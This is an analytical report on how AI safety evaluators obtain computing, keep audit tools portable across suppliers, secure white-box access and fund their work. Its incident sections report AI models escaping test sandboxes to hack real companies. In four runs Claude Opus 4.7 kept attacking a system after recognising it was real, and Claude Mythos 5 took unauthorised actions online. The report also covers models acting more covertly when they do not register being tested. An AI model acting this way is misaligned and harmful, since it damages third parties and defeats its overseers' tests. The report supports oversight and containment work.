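A small group of evaluators could not easily copy GÉANT's procurement. GÉANT began preparing in January 2023 and signed contracts in December 2024. Thirteen people from eight countries spent three days a week for six months scoring 496 bids.

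Buying takes time even under a finished framework. Under the rules in Mina and colleagues' companion guide, an institution that goes straight to the top-ranked supplier must normally give it five working days to complete the contract. The institution can cut this to two days in an emergency such as a ransomware attack, but moving to another cloud doesn't count as an emergency. An evaluator with 10 to 14 days to test a model should therefore sign its contract before the notice arrives.

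### STRIDES and CloudBank

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, runs a discount programme called STRIDES with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It had 2,113 accounts in July 2025, and NIH spent about $8.5 million that year on running and expanding it (NIH, *ODSS-CIT Collaboration 2025*, 2025). Only NIH and researchers with an active NIH award can use the programme (NIH, *About STRIDES*).

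The limit applies to the work as well as the person. NYU's *NIH STRIDES* asks each lead researcher to agree to use the discounted services only for NIH-funded research, and treats any other use as a breach. A university group with an NIH grant to test medical chatbots could run those tests at the STRIDES price, but it couldn't use the same account to test whether an agent can break into a network unless NIH was funding that work too.

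CloudBank, funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives academic researchers in the United States free cloud computing. They apply for an allocation, and CloudBank pays the cloud companies' monthly bills, so researchers don't need a credit card or a purchasing department. Its second phase has $20 million to support about 500 projects a year for five years, according to *UC San Diego Leads $20M Grant to Provide Commercial Cloud Resources* (Dillon, 2025). NSF also lists access to AI models among CloudBank's services.

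The allocations are probably small. If the whole $20 million were spent on computing, the average would be $8,000 per project each year, or 3,200 GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour. That is enough for many of the cheaper evaluations, but only about 1.4% of what the hypothetical evaluator uses in a year. ACCESS, the NSF programme that handles applications, makes CloudBank awards in dollars that researchers can spend on any of four clouds, so a group can at least change supplier without applying again.

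### British government deals

In 2020, the British government and AWS agreed to treat the whole public sector as one customer. Public bodies got an 18% baseline discount in return for three-year commitments, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP signs new three-year AWS deal for £94m* (2024). Neither side has published the details of that agreement or its successor (PublicTechnology, *GDS signs £20m AWS cloud hosting deal*, 2025), so outsiders can't compare the discount with what a large company would get.

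The second AWS agreement ends in October 2026, according to the Government Commercial Agency's *Technology Memorandums of Understanding*. A similar deal with Microsoft runs until October 2029. Any public body can use the AWS agreement, but the savings don't apply to products sold through AWS's marketplace, according to Jisc's *AWS One Government Value Agreement (OGVA)*. An evaluator that buys tools or models through the marketplace should check the price separately.

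Despite these discounts, the government still depends heavily on Amazon and Microsoft. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, says the two companies receive up to 80% of government cloud spending. Computer Weekly reported that the government renewed the AWS deal despite concerns about competition. A discount for committed spending encourages each department to give more of its work to the same supplier.

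The Home Office plans to spend up to £1.06 billion on AWS from December 2027, compared with about £450 million under its 2023 contract, according to ITPro's *AWS cloud contract could cost Home Office over £1 billion*. The figures suggest that a customer can get a discount and still spend far more each year. They don't show that AWS has more than doubled its prices, because the new contract could last four years instead of three and also covers backups.

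In December 2026 the government announced a National Cloud Infrastructure Programme to coordinate about £1 billion a year of cloud spending. Departments already share one agreement but largely buy separately, according to DCMS's *Launch of new National Cloud Infrastructure Programme*. The government wants to rely less on individual suppliers and get better value. It expects the first stage to be in place from late 2027.

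### Which evaluators can join

| Arrangement | Who is eligible | What this means for safety evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OCRE 2024 | Listed European research and education bodies, and some non-profits tied to a national research network | University groups can usually join. An independent non-profit needs to be on the list. |
| STRIDES | NIH and researchers it funds | Only for the NIH-funded project |
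| CloudBank | US academic researchers | University groups, for modest projects |
| UK government deals | UK public bodies | AISI can join, but private evaluators can't |

METR would not normally qualify for any of these. Apollo Research is in Britain, but Jisc opens OCRE mainly to universities, colleges and research council establishments, so Apollo, as a for-profit company, is unlikely to qualify. The specialist evaluators that developers most often invite to test unreleased models therefore have the least access to joint purchasing. An evaluator could work through a university partner if the university signed the contract and the work was really a joint project.

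Joining one of these arrangements would get an evaluator a better price, but it wouldn't even out the evaluator's demand, because in most of them each institution buys its own computing. Two parts of OCRE could support a shared pool. A national network can act as "underwriter", buying cloud services itself and distributing them among its members. Institutions can also hold a joint competition among the suppliers, so several university groups could ask for one block of reserved GPUs to share.

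Governments can buy access to closed models jointly too. In September 2026, the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, agreed to a 27-month deal with OpenAI for discounted access to its models (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). Agencies pay for what they use. The US institute, CAISI, belongs to a federal agency and could save money this way when testing released models or using models to judge transcripts. It would still need a separate agreement with OpenAI to test an unreleased model.

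### Public supercomputers

Governments also own large computers that researchers can use without paying a cloud company. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 processors. In about 42 hours, it could supply the 230,000 GPU-hours that the hypothetical evaluator needs for a year. It is less certain that the evaluator could get time on the machine when it needs it.

| | US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | UK AI Research Resource | European public supercomputers (EuroHPC) |
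| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | Time on existing federally funded machines, plus cloud credits and donated services | Isambard-AI, and Dawn in Cambridge with 1,024 Intel GPUs | JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 GH200 processors, and several other machines |
| Eligibility | US universities, non-profits and public bodies; small companies with federal grants | Mainly UK researchers, with some calls for companies | Researchers, public bodies and companies in participating countries |
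| Getting access | Reviewers assess a written proposal | Reviewers assess proposals, with a quicker route for short projects | Days for small industrial requests, months for the largest scientific ones |
| Security | A separate strand for sensitive data | Shared research machines | Shared research machines |
| Priority for safety testing | Safety and testing were topics in the first call | AISI has priority | Special access for strategic projects and emergencies |

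The NAIRR pilot began in January 2024 and is the only one of the three that METR, as an American non-profit, could clearly apply to. Its first call for proposals covered research on testing and validating AI systems. This helps an evaluator's application, but it doesn't reserve computing hours for the week when a new model arrives.

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government promised it priority on the new national computers. This is the clearest case of public computing that favors safety testing, but it covers only one government body. Outside evaluators have to compete for access with scientists in every other field.

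Public machines are also awkward for testing agents. A supercomputer usually queues jobs and runs each one when enough processors are free, but an agent test needs the model, the sandbox and the judge running at the same time. Shared research computers also often don't let users start the full virtual machines that high-risk tests need. The GH200 combines its GPU with an Arm processor, which can't directly run programs built for ordinary Intel or AMD machines. An evaluator might therefore run an open-weight model on Isambard-AI and keep the sandboxes on a rented cloud. It would need a secure connection between the two and permission from both operators to run an agent that tries to break into computers.

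### What government institutes use and buy

Government institutes combine publicly owned computers, commercial clouds and access that developers grant. AISI can run open-weight models on the national supercomputers and buy cloud services through the government's agreements. Developers give it access to their closed models.

Other evaluators hire outside experts. In 2025, the European Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for help with testing the risks of general-purpose models, including software for evaluating agents. Contracting allows the European AI Office to get tests done without a large technical staff, but the contractors need computing and model access. Kenya's institute wrote tasks for a joint government test but ran no models. It could check such results itself if it had engineers and an allocation on a publicly owned computer.

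### Does public ownership give independence?

A publicly owned computer removes one conflict of interest. The University of Bristol, for example, has no multibillion-dollar stake in Anthropic or OpenAI. But the evaluator then depends on a government, which may want a particular result or change its spending plans.

In August 2024, a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025, it promised Edinburgh £750 million after all. A group that had planned its work around the new machines would have lost them, even though neither decision had anything to do with an evaluator's findings.

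Foreign governments can also restrict evaluators' access. Onwurah said that recent White House decisions had blocked Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). She also called the US Cloud Act a legal "kill switch" over British public services. The Act deals with handing over data, and an order to cut off a service would more likely rest on sanctions or export controls. A British-owned computer gives some protection against both, because no American cloud company holds the data or runs the machine, but it gives none against a decision to withhold a model. If Onwurah's account of the White House decisions is right, AISI could still have been unable to test the tools in question even with every processor in Bristol available.

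Publicly funded computing can run on privately owned machines. CloudBank pays for time on Amazon's, Google's, IBM's and Microsoft's machines, so a researcher with a government award can still depend on a supplier that has invested in the developer under test. The NAIRR pilot also accepted gifts from companies. At its launch, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects. An evaluator using those credits would have much the same conflict of interest as one that got them directly from OpenAI, although a public reviewer would have chosen the project.

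Closed models are the hardest to run on publicly owned computers, because developers rarely let the weights leave their own or a partner's data centres. In January 2025, however, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for research by US nuclear laboratories. This shows that such hosting is possible, but Los Alamos has some of the strictest security in the world, and a university might not get the same terms.

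An evaluator of open-weight models can use a public allocation to replace most of the computing it would otherwise rent from a cloud company. As with a grant, the allocation should last beyond publication, and the provider should not be able to withdraw it over an unwelcome finding. An evaluator of closed models can use public computing to run the judge model and analyse the logs, which may account for a large part of its costs, but the developer still controls the test.

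### Sharing scarce hours in an emergency

Any pool or public machine can run short of capacity when several people need it at once. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the White House, the US Department of Energy and IBM set up a consortium that gave researchers free time on supercomputers owned by governments, universities and companies. Researchers sent in short proposals, a panel ranked them by merit, and a second group matched the best proposals to suitable machines. The process was quick because the owners had already agreed to give up time and many of their ordinary jobs could wait.

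An evaluation pool could use a similar system, but it would need to rank requests by deadline as well as merit. Suppose it has 100,000 GPU-hours left in a month and receives three requests, all invented:

| Request | Hours wanted | Deadline | Equal shares | Urgent work first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find out how an agent escaped its sandbox | 40,000 | 5 days | 33,333 | 40,000 |
| Test a model before release | 80,000 | 10 days | 33,333 | 60,000 |
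| Compare two scoring methods | 50,000 | None | 33,333 | 0 |

Equal shares would leave both urgent jobs short of hours. A first-come, first-served rule could be worse, because the study comparing scoring methods might have applied first and taken half the hours. Under the last rule, the investigation gets all its requested hours and the release test gets three quarters. The release test's staff could probably make up for the missing quarter by running fewer repeats of tasks that the model nearly always passes or fails. The scoring study should get first claim on the following month's hours, or its researchers will have little reason to stay in the pool.

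The pool has to decide in advance what counts as an emergency, since every member will think its own work is urgent. GÉANT's framework has a narrow list of situations that qualify for its faster contracts, including disaster recovery, ransomware and hacks. An evaluation pool might list an agent causing harm outside a test, the theft of model weights, or new evidence that a released model has a dangerous capability. The pool could limit each emergency claim to a week unless the panel renewed it.

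Requests are harder to handle when a developer has given the evaluator short notice. The test may well be urgent, but if the pool always provides emergency hours, developers will have less reason to give evaluators more time. The pool could instead let the evaluator borrow hours against its own later allocation, and publish how much notice the developer gave. It would keep its free emergency hours for incidents that nobody could have scheduled.

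The people who decide on requests for computing time should have no stake in the result. On a public machine, ministers could set the general rules and the size of the emergency reserve but leave individual requests to a panel. Panel members who work for an applicant, or have investments in the developer concerned, should stand aside. The panel may have to keep a request secret until the model is released, but it can publish its decision afterwards, even if it refused the request.

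A pool could hold 10% of its machines in reserve and, until they are needed, let members use them for jobs that save their progress and can stop within an hour, such as grading old transcripts. It should practise the handover at least once a year to check for problems such as jobs that don't restart properly or a duty engineer who can't approve new users at the weekend.

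## Keeping audit tools usable on any supplier

An evaluator can use computing hours on a public supercomputer or in a shared pool only if its software runs there. Most audit tools are free, but many evaluators have built theirs around one cloud. Moving the tools during a two-week test could take up much of that time.

### Four kinds of tools

AISI's Inspect is a harness that divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a solver (the procedure the model follows to attempt each task) and a scorer. The model is a setting, so an evaluator can switch from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, or to an open-weight model on its own GPUs, without rewriting the tasks. Inspect saves each run in a log file, so the evaluator can apply a new scorer later without paying for the rollouts again.

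The isolated test environment is a separate part. AISI's sandboxing tools connect Inspect to containers on one computer, a Kubernetes cluster or full virtual machines. The harness needs only a few operations from each, mainly running a command and reading or writing a file. An engineer can add a new cloud by writing a connector for those operations, without changing the tasks.

Docent, made by Transluce, analyses the records afterwards. The evaluator loads its transcripts and describes in ordinary language what it is looking for, such as an agent that looked up the answer online. A language model reads the transcripts and picks out passages that seem to match. The evaluator checks them, refines the description and searches again. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent on their agent leaderboard and found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

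Docent has to send transcripts to a language model for analysis, which can be a problem when they are confidential. An evaluator testing an unreleased OpenAI model probably can't send that model's output to Anthropic, so the evaluator may need to run Docent on its own machines with an open-weight model.

The last group, secure systems for inspecting a model's internals, is the least developed. They would let an outsider study what happens inside a closed model without taking a copy of it.

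### Why open-source code can be hard to move

An open-source licence lets an evaluator move a tool to another supplier, but someone still has to adapt it. METR's platform, for example, is open source but would need a lot of rebuilding to run outside Amazon's cloud.

To switch suppliers easily, an evaluator needs records that other software can read and model connections that it can replace. It can check the records by opening an old log in a program other than the one that wrote it. Connections need to be replaceable because two suppliers may both accept a request for text but handle tool calls, hidden reasoning or rate-limit errors differently. A harness that doesn't handle those differences could record a failed connection as a failed task.

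Test environments go out of date too. If setting up a task involves installing the latest version of a program, the agent will be tested in a different environment next year. Evaluators should use a fixed version of every component and keep their own copies. The strictest standard is a reproducible build, in which anyone who rebuilds the software from its source gets a bit-for-bit identical file.

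Someone has to update an audit tool when a model company changes its interface. AISI does much of this work for Inspect, so evaluators around the world depend partly on one British government budget. If AISI stopped, they could continue from the published code, but they would have to find and pay engineers themselves.

### An exit test

The way to find out whether an evaluator can leave its supplier is to rerun a fixed evaluation somewhere else. Someone who did not build the original system should do it, using only the written instructions:

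1. Fix the tasks, model version, settings, harness, environments and scorer.
2. Replay some old logs by sending the recorded commands to the new sandboxes, and check that they return the same output and lead to the same scores. This needs no calls to the tested model, so the model's randomness can't explain a difference.
3. Try to reach the internet, the cloud's own control systems and other machines from inside a sandbox.
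4. Run the full evaluation with the live model.
5. Reproduce an old published score from logs copied to the new supplier.
6. Record staff hours, days elapsed and the whole bill, including failed runs.

The scores will differ somewhat by chance. If both suppliers run the same T tasks R times each, and W is how much the result on one task varies between attempts, the standard error of the difference is:

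standard error = √(2W / (R × T))

The earlier agent had 100 tasks and a W of 0.09. An evaluator might accept the new supplier only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 percentage points of zero. With five repeats of each task, the standard error is 1.9 points, and two identical installations would fail this test about half the time. With ten repeats, the standard error is 1.3 points, and they would fail about 8% of the time. Ten repeats take 1,000 rollouts on each supplier, which cost about $1,840 per supplier at the agent leaderboard's average of $1.84 a rollout. The evaluator may already have the rollouts from the current supplier.

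An invented result might look like this:

| Measure | Current supplier | Second supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 52% | 51% |
| Sandboxes that failed to start | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Staff time | 6 hours | 70 hours |
| Computing and token bill | $1,900 | $2,300 |
| Time from request to finished run | 2 days | 11 days |

The scores agree closely enough to pass. But an evaluator with ten days' notice before a release could not have finished in time, so this would still be a failed exit test. At an invented rate of $80 an hour, the extra 64 hours of staff time cost $5,120, while the computing bill rose by only $400.

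If the evaluator keeps the second account, its approved quota and the corrected instructions, the next test should take much less time. Testing once a year is probably enough, with another test after any large change to the platform.

Evaluators of closed models should keep the same model endpoint while changing clouds, and then test a second licensed source for the model separately. If they changed both at once, they couldn't tell which change had affected the score. For an unreleased model, the exit test covers everything except the model.

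### When a supplier or developer buys the tool

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to The Next Web. Many evaluations download their questions or an open-weight model from Hugging Face when they start, and most of those models run on processors sold by Nvidia. Nvidia could leave everything on the site free and still give evaluators a reason to stay with its hardware, for example by making Hugging Face's software work best on Nvidia chips.

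An evaluator can protect itself cheaply against much of this by keeping its own copies of the models and data it uses, along with checksums, which are short codes that show whether a file has changed. The copies would also help if the site were down on the first day of a test.

In May 2025, CoreWeave, one of the smaller GPU clouds, completed its purchase of Weights & Biases, which makes software that records training runs and evaluations. The library that sends the data is open source, but the server that stores and displays it is a commercial product. An evaluator that relied on the server would need to export its records before switching to another tool, and should check that the export includes full transcripts as well as scores. CoreWeave also rents computing to OpenAI, whose models some Weights & Biases customers test.

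RPDI (2026) reports that OpenAI acquired Promptfoo, an open-source program that companies use to run the same tests on models from competing developers. RPDI objects that the tool now belongs to a company whose models it tests. OpenAI can decide which rival models Promptfoo supports first and which new features stay in a paid product, though it can't withdraw code already published under an open licence.

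A tool can also become unavailable without anyone buying its code. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, which sold software for evaluating AI applications. Humanloop closed its service the following month.

None of these cases shows an owner using a tool against an evaluator, but they do show why an evaluator should reread the terms after a sale, especially those on access to stored data, prices and whether the owner may publish or restrict test results. Having already passed an exit test protects an evaluator better than a new owner's promise, which may not last if the owner's plans change.

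### One contractor and four developers

Evaluation companies can become suppliers too. Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, runs cybersecurity tests for several leading developers. During its tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

The models were supposed to be in closed environments, but the machines could reach the internet. Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's online service. Meta said it learned of the breach from Irregular, according to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Gemini guessed a password for the real company's service. In the others, web searches led it to credentials that someone had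 left in public code repositories (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Google said that Gemini stopped each time it realised the company was real, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

The public learned of these breaches one developer at a time between 30 July and 18 September. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular confirmed they were all the same issue. She treats it more as a failure to manage a supplier than as four developers losing control of their models.

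The contractor was not the only one at fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, and neither company had checked every route out of the test or watched the logs closely enough. The models' behaviour also mattered, since in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and kept attacking it.

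Anthropic found the problem by reviewing 141,006 runs, of which six involved a breach. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. A fault at a shared contractor can therefore interrupt dangerous-capability testing at several developers, possibly just before a release. If the contractor's tasks are faulty, all its clients may also get misleading scores, and comparing results across developers won't reveal the error.

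Using a separate contractor for each developer would avoid that, but it would raise the chance of a fault at one or more contractors. Suppose a shared contractor has a 5% chance each year of a serious containment fault that affects all four of its clients. Four separate contractors, each equally careful, would have an 18.5% chance of at least one fault, though almost no chance of four in the same year. The expected number of affected clients is 0.2 a year in both cases. If the smaller contractors were less careful and each had a 15% chance, the chance of at least one fault would be 48%, and the expected number of affected clients would rise to 0.6 a year. The 5% and 15% figures are invented, and the calculations assume that separate contractors' faults are independent.

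Four unconnected contractors would also have to discover and fix their faults separately, so if one found a mistake, a similar one could go unnoticed at the other three. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular notified the relevant developers before the end of the month. Anthropic's review therefore seems to have helped Irregular's other clients.

Well-funded evaluators have also had trouble with containment. In August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI would therefore have needed to limit which outside systems the model could reach or what it could do there, since closing an accidental connection would not have been enough.

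Developers should probably share containment methods and use more than one contractor. Irregular has said it is preparing a paper on how to contain advanced models. Evaluators could run the same published checks on their own systems, and each developer could keep a second contractor ready for its most important tests. Contracts should also require a contractor that finds a fault to promptly tell every affected client and any outside organisation whose systems a model has entered.

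### A stolen key at METR

Small evaluators also have to protect their systems against outsiders, and a single mistake can be expensive. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal machine in Amazon's cloud. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a bug in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days.

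An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key. The key worked only on public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones. But over three weeks, the attacker used it to spend about $600,000 in credits, slightly more than the hypothetical evaluator in earlier examples spends on computing in a year.

METR did not notice sooner partly because its legitimate tests use so many tokens. Its staff were used to strange errors during large runs, and not every user could see rate-limited requests on its usage dashboard. The credits were free, so nobody saw a rising bill, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. An evaluator receiving free credits should ask the developer for a spending limit and an alert.

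METR has since tightened its rules on personal machines and added alerts where suppliers allow them. It pays an outside security firm and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. This spending leaves the non-profit with less money for evaluation. When attackers targeted METR again in May, it turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. If an evaluator had to do that during a ten-day test, it might have to abandon the test.

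*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists stolen credentials among seven categories of risk from outside evaluation. The report, which Google supported, recommends giving each person only the access the job requires and setting an end date for that access. Both measures would have limited the damage at METR. A key that expired after a week would have stopped working for the attacker, and evaluators can usually renew a key in minutes.

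Portability adds to this burden because each extra supplier brings another set of keys, accounts and alerts to manage. An idle backup is an easy target because nobody monitors it. The evaluator can keep the backup switched off between exit tests, store no sensitive keys there, and create new keys when it needs to switch suppliers.

### Reading a model's internals without taking a copy

Evaluators increasingly want to see inside models because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the parts of the model's reasoning that mentioned being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such reasoning reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary API access doesn't let evaluators edit a model's reasoning.

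A model sometimes suspects it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, but the transcripts mentioned this suspicion in only 0.8%. An outsider reading only the transcripts would have missed most of these cases.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish full white-box access, which gives the evaluator everything, from "de facto white-box" access, which lets the evaluator run its own analysis on the whole model but not copy the parameters. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a three-part "glass-box" system for providing de facto white-box access.

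The first is a secure enclave, the protected hardware behind confidential computing. The manufacturer builds a secret number into the chip, and the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how both sides can check what the machine is running. The system calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. The enclave then produces a signed list of those fingerprints, a process called attestation. The evaluator and the developer each compare the list with the software they agreed to, and send their data only if it matches. Each also includes a random number in its request, which shows that the answer is not a recording of an old one.

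The second part is an instrumentation interface, which would let the evaluator request particular measurements from inside the model without seeing the parameters. For example, the evaluator could train a small detector on the internal activity at one layer and request a measurement of how strongly the detector responds to each transcript. If the interface were standard, the evaluator could use the same detector code with several developers.

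The third is controlled output. A filter checks everything that leaves the enclave, to stop the evaluator from gradually reconstructing the model. The size of the output gives a rough idea of the risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator studies 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, and one layer of the model produces 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. Exporting all the activity from that layer would take about 328 gigabytes, compared with 20 kilobytes for one two-byte detector score per transcript. A size limit alone would not be enough, because someone could hide valuable information in a small file or collect it over many requests.

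The filter could also undermine the evaluator's independence. If the developer can review each result before release, it can withhold unfavorable ones and cite security as the reason. Both sides should agree on which kinds of output are permitted before the first run, and the system should record every refusal.

So far, researchers have tested the hardware part but not the whole design. In 2024, AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran biology questions on GPT-2 in an enclave. Both the model and the questions were public, so the test put no real secrets at risk. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the run took under two hours once setup was complete.

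The 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the first with a private model and private questions. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set about harmful content in Singapore. Both organizations examined only the model's answers. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 Nvidia post for the figure of under 5% computing overhead, so that figure may not hold for a system that also records internal activity.

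The instrumentation interface still has to be built, and researchers will then need to check that its measurements are accurate and don't reveal too much. The glass-box proposal suggests starting with a small pilot facility and describes three setups that divide trust differently between the parties.

That choice matters because the Gemini test relied on Google to vouch for its own cloud. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud supplier and the chip manufacturer collude against them, so the test required more trust in Google than the basic design does. Running the same test on another company's cloud, with verification that Google doesn't control, would give AVERI better protection.

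Evaluators can do that in a few places. Google's machine combined an Nvidia H100 with Intel's memory protection, and Microsoft rents protected H100 machines with AMD processors. *TRUCE* (2024) also lists Amazon's Nitro system, but Nitro's enclaves were designed for ordinary processors, so an evaluator should confirm that Amazon can protect a GPU before planning to use one. An evaluator who moves between these clouds has to check a new set of software fingerprints and still depends on Nvidia, whose newer Blackwell processors also have a protected mode.

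The Gemini test used a single H100, while the largest models need many processors working together. Trask and colleagues plan to try protected clusters next. For now, an evaluator that wants to study the internals of a leading closed model will usually have to work inside the developer's systems. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. OpenAI has since agreed to host evaluators, though on its own terms.

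## Who should pay for evaluation computing

Somebody has to pay for evaluation computing, whether the evaluator rents its own machines or works inside a developer's systems. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who is paying evaluators and says they need a viable business model. The money could come from philanthropists, governments, the developer being evaluated, or a fund that developers pay into but don't control.

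### How much goes on computing

No leading evaluator appears to publish the share of its budget that it spends on computing, but METR's tax filing for 2024 gives an upper limit for METR's computing spending. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR received $13.6 million in contributions that year and spent $8.2 million. Salaries and executive pay made up just under half of the spending. The remaining $4.2 million must have covered computing along with costs such as offices and contractors, but ProPublica's summary does not list computing separately.

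METR's spending is also a poor measure of how much computing it uses, because developers give it so many free tokens. In 2026, an attacker used a stolen METR key to spend $600,000 in credits, equal to 7% of METR's total spending in 2024. If METR had to pay list prices, tokens could be one of its biggest costs.

The only clearly itemised grant for computing is the $600,000 that Epoch AI received. Epoch AI reports that Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in general support three months later. The computing grant is less than 3% of the two grants combined, but Epoch AI may also spend some of the general support on computing.

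Evaluators could easily publish the estimated value of the free tokens they receive, so that funders could see how large a grant it would take to replace those tokens. For example, the *Financial Transparency* page of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists free access to OpenAI's products in March 2026 at an estimated value of $120,000.

### Philanthropy and government

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to the August 2026 entry in its *Updates*. That is about five times the contributions it received in all of 2024, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. At METR's 2024 rate of spending, $71 million would cover more than eight years, but METR has since taken on more expensive work, such as investigating AI incidents.

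Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that works through the non-profit TED. In October 2024 the group committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND. RAND (2024) said the project would test each new generation of leading models before release.

METR needs researchers as well as money. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough of them despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* More funding for computing would do little for an evaluator that lacks the staff to use it.

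Developers have no say in which evaluators a philanthropist supports, but philanthropists have their own views. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. A donor who believes AI is dangerous might prefer an evaluator who keeps finding danger. METR's varied donors give it some protection. It also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, so it could probably survive losing any one of them.

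Less famous evaluators have a harder time raising money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the field. METR's $71 million weakens that argument somewhat, but METR is the best-known evaluator and received the money at a time of intense public interest. Even Epoch AI has had to renew its general support from Coefficient Giving every 12 to 18 months.

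Governments could pay more and for longer. So far they have mostly paid METR modest sums. The UK's AISI is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Governments can also cancel their plans, as Britain did with £1.3 billion of computing projects in 2024, and a government that wants its AI industry to thrive may not welcome unfavourable findings about that industry.

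### When the developer pays its own examiner

The developer being evaluated can most easily afford to pay. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is small for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. Accenture has another interest in Anthropic's success, because Anthropic invites Accenture's clients to deploy Claude through their Accenture account team.

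Financial auditors have had similar conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it, and Koivula and Tlaie say the firm ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they test.

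That rule would leave the fee for the evaluation itself, and credit ratings show how such a fee can bias results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities the banks sold, many of which depended on risky mortgages. A bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could take its business to another. This gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, and many risky securities got top ratings. Investors relied on those ratings until house prices fell and the securities lost much of their value.

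A developer that shops around for evaluators can bias the published results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a model deserves to fail, but tests are noisy and each evaluator has an independent 30% chance of passing it by mistake. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 30% chance of a pass. If it hires three and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to 66%. If it has to publish all three results, the chance that all are passes is less than 3%.

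AI evaluators may depend more on each client than credit rating agencies do, because there are only a few leading developers and losing one could mean losing a large part of the business. But developers have less reason to shop around for a favorable evaluator, since most AI evaluations are voluntary and don't end in a grade that the developer needs in order to sell its product. The temptation to shop around will grow if more laws reward a passing result, as Connecticut's pilot does by letting companies use one as evidence in court. Illinois requires its auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier developers, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so it could matter a great deal whether auditors can charge an ordinary fee and still meet that requirement.

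AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, has suggested a compromise in which "auditees can pay but not select". MINT Lab reports that he also raised the idea of pooled industry funding. He was most confident that evaluators need some explicit policy, because otherwise they could gradually start taking developers' money and lowering their standards.

### A voluntary industry fund

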